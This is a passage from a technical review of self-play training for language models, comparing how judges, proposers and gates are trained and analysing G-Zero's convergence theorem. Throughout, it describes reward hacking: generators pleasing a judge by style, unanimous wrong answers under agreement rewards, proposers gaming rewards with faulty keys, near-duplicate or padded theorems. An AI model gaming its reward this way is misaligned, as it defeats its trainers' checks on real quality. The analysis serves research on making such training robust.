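| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 | 53.07 | 15.31 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 | – | – |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 | 58.55 | 23.41 |

The 4B model improved in all ten rounds when the judge was trained with it. With a frozen judge, it improved at the same rate for three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues conclude that the generator had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish.

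With the judge frozen, the 4B model still gained 6.79 points on open-ended tasks. Training the judge added 4.44 points, for a total gain of 11.23, but it added only 1.66 of the 9.47 points gained on verifiable tasks. Removing either kind of pair lowered the open-ended average, to 18.71 without subtask-amplification pairs and to 19.55 without role-asymmetry pairs.

With a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge from the same series, the open-ended average was 19.58, more than 3 points higher than with the frozen 8B judge. This result does not fit easily with the idea that a judge's ability sets a ceiling on progress, because the smaller judge would then be expected to stop progress sooner. Training the 3B judge raised the average to 22.33, so training helped at both sizes, but the choice of frozen judge changed the average by about as much.

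The gains also depend heavily on the starting model. Two thirds of the 4B model's open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 6.22 to 28.56. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, tend to do badly on this benchmark, so almost any sensible preference training could raise their scores a lot. When Chu and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, the open-ended average rose only from 16.97 to 17.32. That model is also smaller and from another family, so the experiment doesn't show which difference made the gain smaller.

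### How often the labels were right

Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two answers in each of the judge's training pairs. They presented every pair in both orders and dropped ties.

Claude preferred the generator's answer in 87.9% of role-asymmetry pairs in the first round. That share fell to about 66% in later rounds but never went below 60%. In subtask-amplification pairs, Claude preferred the combined answer 21.1% of the time in the first round. That share stayed below 50% until round four and later reached 70 to 80%.

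In the early rounds, the order of the pairs was an assumption, although the abstract describes it as "known in advance", and for subtask-amplification pairs the assumption was mostly wrong. Because the two kinds of pair were equally common, only about 55% of the first-round labels agreed with Claude, barely better than chance. Chu and colleagues explain that dividing a task helps only once the generator can solve the parts reliably.

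The bad labels did no visible damage, perhaps because each round gives the judge only eight small updates. The version with a trained judge began to outperform the one with a frozen judge at about the time the subtask-amplification labels became mostly right. This fits the claim that the subtask-amplification pairs sustain the improvement. It also suggests leaving them out until round four, which the ablations don't test.

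The decline in the role-asymmetry pairs is harder to interpret. Chu and colleagues attribute it to harder requests, on which both models write poor answers. A generator that was learning to get higher ratings from its judge without writing better answers could produce the same decline, although the rising benchmark scores count against this explanation.

### The rerun of G-Zero

The J-Zero team, which had an interest in the outcome, did the reruns in the table. G-Zero gained 1.31 points on open-ended tasks with the 4B model and 2.08 with the 8B model, and it peaked in round two. Chu and colleagues took some care to run G-Zero fairly. They kept its original proposer batch size and its method of training a small set of added weights after finding that their own settings made it worse.

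Huang and colleagues found G-Zero's AlpacaEval gain with a Llama model that the J-Zero team didn't use, but both teams tested Qwen3-8B-Base. The table compares how that model's scores changed on the benchmarks both teams used. G-Zero's results are from its second round.

| Benchmark | G-Zero, original | G-Zero, rerun | R-Zero in the G-Zero paper | R-Zero, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | −0.47 | +5.46 | −0.90 | +5.44 |
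| IFEval | +1.22 | +4.26 | −4.82 | +4.36 |
| AIME 2024 | +0.73 | +2.19 | +4.50 | +3.44 |
| AIME 2025 | +5.21 | +1.87 | +6.15 | +3.33 |

G-Zero did better in the rerun than in the original on everything except AIME 2025. But R-Zero also did much better, so the advantage that Huang and colleagues had found for G-Zero in conversation and instruction following disappeared. A change of judge may explain part of this. Chu and colleagues scored AlpacaEval with Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model than the original judge, and even the untrained model scored 12.93 instead of 8.94. The new judge can't explain the IFEval results, however, because a program checks those.

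The peak at round two is also only weak evidence that G-Zero can't keep improving. Chu and colleagues stopped each method as soon as either average fell, so a brief dip would look the same as a lasting decline. The original experiments ended after two rounds, while the Qwen model's overall average was still rising.

### How independent is the judge?

J-Zero's title includes "Zero Data", but its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that other researchers trained on a large collection of preference pairs curated by people and AI systems. The judge therefore starts with extensive outside information about good answers. R-Zero and G-Zero use no such model, so J-Zero's advantage over them may not come from training the judge. Comparing J-Zero with a version of itself that keeps the judge frozen is more informative.

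The labels are also not fully independent of the judge. The judge doesn't score the answers in a role-asymmetry pair, but it has already influenced how the generator writes. Suppose the judge slightly favours letters with headings. The generator learns to add headings, while the proposer, which gets no reward for its answers, doesn't. In the next set of pairs, the letters with headings are labelled as better, and training on these pairs strengthens the judge's preference for headings.

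The labels in subtask-amplification pairs may favour longer answers, because an answer assembled from three to five parts will often be longer and cover more points than one written in a single attempt. The prompt for combining the parts includes an instruction not to be "unnecessarily verbose", but the two answers are not matched for length. A judge could therefore predict many of the labels correctly by counting words.

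The best evidence against this concern comes from RM-Bench, a test of reward models that varies the style of answers separately from their quality. Over the ten rounds, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on hard pairs, where the better answer is plainer, and fell from 97.40% to 96.66% on easy pairs, where the better answer is more elaborate. If the judge were learning to reward polish, its accuracy should have fallen on hard pairs and risen on easy ones. The judge may have learned from role-asymmetry pairs in which the proposer's answer was long but poor.

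But RM-Bench uses a fixed set of answers, and reward models tend to fail on the new kinds of answer that a policy learns to write. IFEval provides some evidence that the generator's style did shift. Its strict version checks the answer as written, while its loose version also accepts an answer that meets the requirements once the first line, the last line or the formatting marks are removed. When a request counts only if every requirement is met, the gap between the two scores for the 8B model grew from 5.4 to 12.2 points. The loose score rose by about 10 points and the strict score by only 3, leaving the strict score below R-Zero's and G-Zero's. More answers evidently had an introduction, a closing line or extra formatting that broke the user's instructions. The judge may have encouraged this, but so may the generator's prompt, which asks it to reason step by step and put its final answer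 in a box.

The open-ended scores can't settle the question because they also come from language models. The scorers, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, are from different families than the judge, but Zhou's audit showed that judges from different families often accept the same errors. AlpacaEval's length correction removes only one shared bias. The 4B model's 11.6-point gain on IFEval is firmer evidence of improvement, though IFEval measures whether answers meet explicit requirements, not whether they are tactful. People could test the judge directly by comparing pairs of similar-length answers from late rounds without seeing its scores.

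### Other ways to train an evaluator

J-Zero is one of several systems in which the evaluator changes during training. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) and *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) use a single model for every role. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026; a different Li from the first author of GAMESMITH) trains a model to write rubrics for a frozen marker. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called MASS, which gives the evaluator no training of its own.

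The last column of the table shows each system's score without and with evaluator training. The scores come from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| System | What changes the evaluator | What limits drift | Effect of training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-Zero | Pairs ordered by how the answers were made | Labels that ignore its scores | 16.37 → 20.81, open-ended average |
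| SERL | Reward for agreeing with its own overall ranking | Swapped positions and a length rule | 54.50 → 59.90, AlpacaEval |
| EvoLM | Reward for rubrics that favour newer answers | Frozen marker and a drift penalty | 67.5 → 69.3, 12 benchmarks |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | Reward for a readable score, and shared weights | Written marking rules and a question filter | 57.24 → 59.87, 22 benchmarks |
| MASS | Shared weights only | No dedicated safeguard | Not tested |

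### Consistency as a reward

SERL has no proposer and takes its requests from existing datasets. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to each request and compares every pair four times. An answer's reward and rank depend on how many comparisons it wins. Each verdict then receives +1 if it matches the ranking, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if the two answers are tied. If letter A ranks above letter B and three of the four verdicts favour A, those three receive +1 and the fourth receives −1.

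This method applies R-Zero's vote to preferences instead of answers, and it has the same weakness. A judge that always picks the longer letter is perfectly consistent and earns the full reward. Ou and colleagues therefore ignore a comparison if the winner's length differs from the loser's by 20% or more, and give shorter winners extra credit. They also swap the order of the answers in half of the comparisons.

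Both rules were necessary. Without swapping, the judge began to favour whichever answer came second, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 59.90 to 54.01. Without the length rule, summaries grew past 1,000 tokens within a few steps, compared with about 600 in the full method. But these rules correct only the biases the researchers already knew about, so nothing in SERL would correct a judge that consistently preferred, for example, cheerful openings.

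### Training the rubric writer

EvoLM divides the evaluator in two. One Qwen3-8B model answers requests and writes rubrics, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model marks the answers against them. The rubric writer's reward is

$$0.7\,\big(s^+ - s^-\big) + 0.3\,f$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the marker's scores for the better and worse answers, and $f$ is 1 if the rubric has the right format and 0 otherwise. In the main version, the "better" answer is a current one and the "worse" answer comes from 20 to 100 training steps earlier. J-Zero's role-asymmetry pairs are similar in practice, since the proposer never trains on answering and probably still answers much as the base model would. Both methods assume that training has improved the generator. If it has only made the letters longer, the rubric writer earns its reward by asking for length.

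Training made the rubrics more concrete. For one mathematics problem, most of the weight went to a criterion that stated the expected answer, a maximum area of 144, so the marker only had to look for that number. This resembles Zhou's remedy of making the judge answer first, and both suit tasks with a definite answer.

EvoLM averaged 1.8 points higher with trained rubrics than with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B, and the two coding benchmarks account for the entire difference. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test, the trained rubrics did worse, at 42.2% compared with 45.9%. The choice of marker had no consistent effect. A 0.6-billion-parameter marker gave an average of 67.9, but an earlier version of the work, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* (2026), reports 70.0 with a marker of that size and a simpler reward, so differences of a point or two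 are weak evidence.

Li and colleagues also trained the same model with a frozen Skywork-Reward-V2 judge, from the same series as J-Zero's. The judge ranked 86.4% of answers correctly on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics and small marker, but the policy trained with it was the worst, with an average of 59.7. A judge can therefore do well on a fixed test and still give poor results in training. This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on J-Zero's RM-Bench results. J-Zero did much better with a frozen Skywork judge, but it started from base models and trained the generator for about 150 steps, compared with 500 in EvoLM's experiment.

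Other systems tie the rubric writer to something more stable than the generator's latest answers. *EvoRubrics* (2026) rewards the rubric writer for staying close to rubrics prepared in advance. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks each criterion's validity and also measures agreement among several rubrics, combining the two. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) updates the rubric writer only when the current rubrics no longer distinguish between the generator's answers.

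### When the evaluator has no lessons of its own

MASS offers some evidence that a model can get better at judging without being trained to do so. Copies of one Qwen3.6-27B model work as a team on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. The model then compares the results and revises the instructions that divide up the work. After several revisions, it trains on records of the team's work, but never on examples of evaluation. Its agreement with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 about which result was better rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle of revision and training, and to 93% after two.

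In a separate test, Lee and colleagues replaced the evaluator with GPT-5.5 and found that this helped less than also replacing the model that revises the instructions. They conclude that revision limits progress more than evaluation does. This may be specific to their tasks, which produce code and measured results that are easier to compare than two tactful letters. Their evaluator also ranks 18 attempts at each task, and the best 15 become training data, so even a poor ranking would change the data only slightly.

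The judge in Multi-Agent Evolve gets even less guidance from its reward. It scores questions and answers from 1 to 10 and earns the full reward for any reply that contains exactly one score in the right format, so it could give every answer a 10 without losing any reward. The main protection against this is its written instructions, which require a score of 3 or less for any factual or logical error. Chen and colleagues report that training stayed stable for more than 250 steps with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

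Turning off the judge's training lowered the average by 2.63 points, slightly more than turning off the generator's did. Since the judge learns only to write scores in a readable form, its training probably helps by giving the other roles usable rewards, not by improving its judgement. Removing the filter that rejects questions scoring below 0.7 lowered the average the most, by 3.72 points.

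## The view that control over tasks matters more than the reward

Removing Multi-Agent Evolve's question filter hurt its performance more than turning off its judge's training. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Survive or Collapse* that self-play stays stable under almost any reward if a strict data gate keeps bad tasks out of the training pool, and that no reward can keep it stable without one.

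### Seven training runs

Their setup closely follows Absolute Zero, with one Qwen3-4B-Base model as both proposer and solver, but the only task is to predict a Python program's output. As in Absolute Zero, the gate admits a program only if it runs without error and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every readable proposal enters the pool.

The generator trains on one of two rewards. The correctness reward is 1 if the prediction matches the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. The *agreement reward* ignores the interpreter. The generator answers each task 16 times, and each answer earns the share of the 16 that match it, itself included:

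$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of answers equal to } a_i}{16}$$

The program that doubles a number and adds one returns 7 for an input of 3. If 10 of 16 attempts answer 8 and the other six answer 7, each wrong answer earns 0.625 and each right one earns 0.375. GRPO converts these rewards to advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29, so the update makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 attempts answer 8, each earns the full reward of 1, all the advantages are zero, and the reward can no longer push the generator back toward 7.

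The proposer earns 1 minus the generator's success rate over eight further attempts. Pu and colleagues measured that rate against either the interpreter's output or the proposer's own written answer. The table shows accuracy on held-out tasks, with results for a small artificial language in the last column.

| Proposer's answer key | Generator's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
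| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Interpreter | Correctness | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own answer | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Correctness | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own answer | Correctness | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own answer | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, the agreement reward came within four points of the correctness reward on Python, but without the gate, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every reward. In the ungated runs with the agreement reward, the average reward exceeded true accuracy by almost 1 within about 200 steps, so the generator's attempts were nearly unanimous and nearly always wrong.

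The ungated runs with the correctness reward failed for a different reason. The proposer drifted toward programs whose output can change each time they are run, for instance because it depends on the order in which Python lists a set's members. No prediction can reliably match such an output, so the reward became uninformative.

### What the artificial language shows

The artificial language has 15 operators, two whole-number variables and one whole-number output. An expression always gives the same result on the same input, so the proposer can't write an ambiguous task. Without the gate, training with the agreement reward still reduced accuracy below that of the untrained model. The runs with the correctness reward did not collapse.

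The claim that no reward is enough without a gate therefore holds only where the proposer can write tasks with no definite answer. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the language's interpreter acts as an implicit gate. Their results also fit the simpler explanation that the Python gate helps the correctness reward mainly by keeping its answer key reliable. If the answer key is always right, an accurate reward prevents collapse without a separate filter.

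It is less clear whether the gate also helped the model learn the artificial language. The test has only 150 expressions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to distinguish one ungated run's 0.58 from a gated run's 0.60.

### A proposer with access to the truth

Two of the ungated Python runs used the agreement reward, and the one whose proposer had access to the interpreter's outputs collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They attribute it to such a proposer concentrating on clean, well-structured programs. The generator's attempts come to agree more quickly on these than on messy ones, and the agreement reward doesn't depend on whether the shared answer is right.

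The reward formulas may be another cause. The proposer's reward is highest when the generator is wrong, and the generator's is highest when its attempts agree, so both roles get the maximum reward when all the attempts give the same wrong answer.

In the artificial language, the order of the final scores was reversed, with 0.38 when the interpreter was the proposer's answer key and 0.18 when it was not. Each configuration has only one score, so the paradox may not be a general effect.

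### How much a gate can leak

In runs with the agreement reward and the proposer's own answers, Pu and colleagues then let through a random fraction of the tasks that had failed the check. When they let through 5%, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while held-out accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy collapsed between 20% and 40%, falling from 0.651 to 0.004.

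A broader average that included other kinds of test hid even this collapse. At a 40% leak, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value, and it fell below that value only at a 70% leak.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500 accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which the same leak from the start barely lowered accuracy, so repeated runs might differ a lot.

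A strict gate also failed to sustain learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and progress stalled once the generator exhausted the older tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the proposer's limited ability to write new tasks of suitable difficulty, and suggest adding outside tasks periodically.

### Collapse on valid problems

A strict gate may not be enough either. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a proposer, on existing mathematics problems, using R-Zero's kind of vote over 32 answers as the reward. The problems had known answers, though the training didn't use those answers, so a validity gate would have had little to remove.

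On two of the three problem sets, the model reached about the same peak accuracy as one trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, it performed similarly until between 400 and 600 steps, then collapsed into writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This behaviour maximises the reward because identical answers always agree.

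*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested a range of rewards based on a model's own outputs and found that they helped while the model's confidence matched its correctness, but all eventually failed, whatever the training settings. Yang and colleagues describe later safeguards, including one that intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched, but note that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

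The gated agreement runs may have stayed stable because they lasted at most 700 steps and their penalty for drifting from the starting model had a coefficient ten times as large as the one Shafayat and colleagues used. The shortage of new tasks may also have helped. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only 30 problems, the model settled on an answer to each one, the gradient vanished, and accuracy held up. The gate may therefore have postponed the collapse without removing its cause.

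Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse in several ways, only some of which involved changing the tasks. Training on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by how often the model's attempts agreed, stayed stable for three full passes and did about as well as training on the whole set with true answers. Training on the full set was also stable when they changed only the reward, by taking the votes once from the starting model and never updating them. They could also stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled sample.

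*PhysEvolve* (2026) describes another failure on valid tasks. In a simple form of self-play, a physics simulator supplied the true outcomes, but the reward gave partial credit for near misses. On one type of task, the average reward was 0.373, although the generator never gave an exactly correct answer in 100 rounds. It earned partial credit by giving stock answers, such as an initial velocity of zero or the middle value of a range.

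### How proposers cheat

A proposer can also exploit its reward with tasks that would pass a simple validity check. The crudest way is to write impossible tasks, such as Kuba and colleagues' example of a request for a submarine that runs on a scuba tank. Giving no reward for tasks that the generator never solves removes this incentive, provided the check on the answers is accurate.

If the proposer also writes the answer key, it can make an easy task look difficult by writing a faulty key. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in tool use and logic puzzles. Its proposer earns R-Zero's reward for tasks solved about half the time, but only if the task is valid. The proposer works from a library of "skills", each containing instructions, examples and program checks for one type of task. A valid task must have the right format and pass the skill's checks.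 For tool use, the proposer's answer must also match the most common answer among ten attempts by the generator.

That last condition relies on the vote again, so it rejects a sound task if the generator usually gets it wrong and admits a faulty one if both roles make the same mistake. For logic puzzles, a program does the checking.

On tool use, Skill Self-Play raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 60.2 to 66.7, compared with 64.1 for self-play without skills. It raised Ministral-3-8B from 20.7 to 63.6. Without skills, Ministral stayed at 20.8 because it could write hardly any valid tasks. Much of Ministral's gain probably comes from learning the required format, which it had often failed to follow. Without skills, the proposer couldn't write any valid logic puzzles, and its tool-use tasks clustered around a few subjects. Too much control also hurt results, since a pool of only skill-based tasks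 did worse on one benchmark than a pool in which half the tasks were free proposals.

Tasks can also be valid and varied but useless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to prove 3,323 target theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. When the proposer wasn't shown the targets and its reward depended only on difficulty, it wrote many theorems that the generator could sometimes prove, but training on them solved no more targets than ordinary reinforcement learning.

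Showing the proposer an unsolved target and asking for a simpler, related theorem worked better, but the proposer then found another shortcut, writing theorems that were hard but of little use for training. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length.

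The remedy was a third role, the Guide, which is a frozen copy of the starting model that scores the proposed theorems:

$$G = \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})$$

The Guide scores a theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and its complexity from 0 to 4, and sets redundancy to 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. $G$ is zero if complexity is 3 or more. The proposer's reward is $G$ times the generator's failure rate, but it is zero for theorems that the generator never proves and for the 30% it finds easiest. Suppose the generator proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. $G$ is then 6, and the proposer earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. An equally difficult theorem with a string of unrelated alternatives earns nothing.

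Bailey and colleagues extrapolated their results to estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, given that such estimates varied by about 1.1 points when the researchers refitted them to parts of the data. The proposer trained without the Guide had learned to cheat, but it was still more useful than a proposer that received no training.

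The generator's training method also mattered, and control over the tasks could not make up for a poor one. With CISPO, a relative of GRPO, the generator lost almost all variety in its answers. It then solved most tasks either always or never, which left the proposer with hardly any reward. As a result, self-play added essentially nothing to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Finally, a gate can only filter the tasks that the proposer writes. According to *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), training can directly correct a false belief only if the proposer writes a task on which the belief predicts the wrong output. In *PhysEvolve*, 100 rounds of the simple version of self-play produced no questions about the effects of intervening in a scene, because the system worked only from recordings of undisturbed events.

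### Paying the proposer for what the generator learns

Many of these failures occur because difficulty is a poor proxy for whether the generator learns something useful from a task. An earlier method, SOAR, measures this learning directly by training a copy of the generator on each group of tasks and testing the copy, but the extra training takes a lot of compute.

*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the benefit without training a copy. The gradient of a task describes how the loss on its solution changes with each of the model's weights, and a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let $g$ be the gradient for a proposed task and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for a set of reference problems that the researchers want the model to get better at. A small step of size $\eta$ on the task lowers the reference loss by approximately $\eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$. This product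 also grows with the size of $g$, so the proposer's reward uses only the directions:

$$r = \cos(g, g_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

In a model with two weights and a reference gradient of (1, 0), a task with gradient (3, 4) would earn a reward of 0.6. A task with gradient (0, 5) would earn nothing, because training on it wouldn't affect the reference problems. If the two tasks were equally difficult, Absolute Zero would give them the same reward.

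The researchers tested this reward in Absolute Zero's coding loop, with 32 solved mathematics problems as the reference. Over three runs, average scores were 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with Absolute Zero's own reward. The mathematics result is uncertain because the CompassPlay runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Each step takes about a third longer with the CompassPlay reward. At equal computing time, near the end of the Absolute Zero runs, the advantage was only about 1 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

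Proposers can exploit this reward as well. In a Lean experiment, the proposer could see a theorem, and the reference was the generator's own proof of it. The proposer learned to copy the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-duplicates, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the share to below 0.5%. With this correction, CompassPlay matched the final result of a difficulty reward using 40% fewer GPU-hours, but after equal numbers of iterations it had solved only 21 more theorems (2,031 compared with 2,010).

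In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also removed the reference problems. They started two small models from random weights. One writes programs in a minimal programming language, and the other, the learner, trains to predict the programs' output bytes. Rewarding the first model for difficulty fails here because random bytes are the hardest to predict but contain nothing to learn.

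Their reward instead measures how closely the gradient for a program's output aligns with the change in the learner's weights over the second half of training so far. The idea is that learnable patterns push the weights in a consistent direction, while noise does not. The loop needs no gate to screen out invalid tasks, because every string of instructions runs and the next byte is always the correct answer.

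The learner's predictions of web text improved even though it never trained on natural data. An ensemble of models with 1 million parameters needed 5.34 bits per byte, compared with 7.75 after training on the output of random programs and 8 for uniform guessing. Shuffling the rewards among programs worsened the score to 5.96, so the reward identifies useful programs. Rewarding the measured drop in loss gave a worse score of 7.40, though some of those runs went badly wrong. Cowsik and colleagues chose their reward after trying several at small scale, and none of their models had more than 25 million parameters.

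### A gate for essays

In Pu and colleagues' experiments, the gate is a code executor that checks whether a task has a single definite answer. The check also produces that answer, so the correctness reward is available for every admitted task. The same rule would reject every essay request, because an essay request has many good answers. A gate for essays would have to check that the request is clear, that the generator can fulfil it, and that some attempts are better than others in ways that matter.

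A program can detect repeated requests or missing information, but detecting other flaws takes judgement. SCOPE's quality gates use a language model for this, while G-Zero's filter keeps half of the proposals regardless of their quality. Experience with the Guide suggests that a model can recognize bad tasks once people have described them. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long test run and revised the Guide's instructions whenever they found a new flaw. Judging a request may also be easier than judging an answer, since seeing what is wrong with the submarine request takes little expertise.

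The Python runs collapsed once the gate admitted somewhere between 20% and 40% of the invalid tasks. Most of the judges in Zhou's audit accepted more than half of the wrong answers even before training, so a language-model gate that was equally lenient about requests would be well above that threshold. The comparison is rough, because the threshold comes from one coding task. It may also understate the risk, because the Python gate admitted invalid tasks at random and the proposer couldn't learn which ones would get through. A language model makes systematic errors, which a proposer can learn to exploit during training.

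One could imitate the executor's double run by having a judge rank the same letters twice, presented in a different order each time, and dropping the request if the rankings disagree. This would remove requests where the judge was only guessing. It would not catch a consistent bias, and SERL's consistency reward has the same limitation.

Bailey and colleagues are more optimistic about imperfect checks, because people often learn from problems they set themselves even though they can't verify their solutions perfectly. But the rewards based on learning don't avoid the difficulty of checking solutions. CompassPlay computes its gradients from verified solutions or solutions supplied by a dataset, so someone would first have to decide which letters are good. If the generator's letters had already been getting longer, a reward based on its recent movement would favour tasks that made them longer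 still.

A perfect gate would keep bad requests out of training, but the loop would still need a way to tell which response is better. The agreement reward fails on resignation letters for the same reason R-Zero's vote does, even when the request is sensible.

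## What the guarantee for hint-based self-play proves

G-Zero always treats the hinted answer as better than the unhinted one. Huang and colleagues support this rule with a theorem about an idealized version of their method. If the proposer explores widely enough and the rule is right often enough, at least one round produces a generator close to the best one available. The proof assumes both conditions and doesn't establish that G-Zero meets either.

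### The statement

Suppose that every answer $a$ to a question $q$ has a true quality $R^\star(q,a)$. The theorem ranks policies by

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^\star(q,a)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is the average quality of a policy's answers to real users' questions, minus the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Let $\pi^\star$ be the policy with the highest $J$ among those the generator can represent. With high probability, at least one round $t_0$ among the first $T$ satisfies

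$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_{t_0}) \le \tilde O\!\left(\varepsilon + \frac{\sqrt{\eta}}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an accuracy chosen in advance, $\eta$ measures the damage from wrong labels, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The informal version in the main text leaves out $\kappa$, which depends on $B$, a limit on how much two answers can differ in quality. Dividing by $\kappa$ multiplies the noise by about 5 if $B$ is 1 and by about 22 if $B$ is 3.

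Reaching this accuracy takes roughly $C_Q\,d/\alpha_S^2$ rounds, with $d/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ preference pairs in each. The *feature dimension* $d$ is the number of measurable properties that determine an answer's quality. $C_Q$ measures the mismatch between the proposer's questions and real ones. If resignation letters make up 2% of real requests but only 0.5% of the training pool, $C_Q$ is at least 4. The *coverage constant* $\alpha_S$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the pairs show how the generator still differs from the best policy. If the generator lacks tact and every hint is about formatting, $\alpha_S$ is close to zero. Lowering $\alpha_S$ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the number of rounds by 100.

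The experiments fall far short of these requirements. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) suggests using a language model's last hidden layer as its features. For the 8-billion-parameter models that Huang and colleagues trained, that gives 4,096 features, so the guarantee would require thousands of rounds even if $C_Q$ and $\alpha_S$ were both 1, whereas the reported results come from two rounds.

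### The six assumptions

| Assumption | What it requires | G-Zero in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Linear reward | Quality is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, with unknown weights $\theta^\star$ | Nobody has identified such features |
| 2. Bradley–Terry preferences | The chance that a rater prefers an answer depends only on the quality gap | Not tested |
| 3. Policy class | The generator reweights a fixed reference model according to the same features | The reference model changes every round |
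| 4. Label noise | Wrong labels have a total effect of at most $\sqrt\eta$ | Not measured |
| 5. Coverage | $C_Q$ is finite and $\alpha_S$ is above zero in every round | Not measured |
| 6. Exact training | The generator exactly minimizes the standard DPO loss, plus a small penalty on large weights, over all pairs so far | A limited amount of training with a length-normalized loss |

The first three assumptions are common simplifications in theoretical work on DPO. Assumption 5 is more demanding, but some condition like it is hard to avoid. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites an earlier result that, for DPO on a fixed dataset, a low training loss guarantees good performance only if the data has broad coverage.

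Huang and colleagues attribute this coverage to the proposer's repetition penalty. But that penalty doesn't depend on the hints, so a hundred differently worded requests could all train the generator to use numbered lists.

### How the proof works

For each pair, let $w$ be the features of the hinted answer minus those of the unhinted one. The proof keeps a running record of the directions in which these differences have pointed:

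$$\Sigma_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_{s,i}\,w_{s,i}^{\top}$$

Here $m$ is the number of pairs per round, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. $\Sigma_t$ is large in directions that many pairs have covered and small in the others.

The proof first limits the error in the weights that DPO has implicitly learned, $\hat\theta_t$. Measured on the scale that $\Sigma_t$ sets, their distance from the true weights is at most

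$$r = \frac{2}{\kappa}\big(s + \sqrt{\eta}\big) + 2\sqrt{\lambda}\,B.$$

The term $s$ is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as $m$ grows. Earlier training affects which pairs the generator produces later, so the proof bounds $s$ with the kind of bound that *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) developed for learners whose past results determine what data they collect next.

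The $\sqrt\eta$ term arises because, in DPO with linear features, reversing a label changes that pair's gradient by $w$, up to sign and scale, whatever the generator has learned so far. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use the same property in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* to calculate, before training starts, how much damage an attacker could do by reversing each label.

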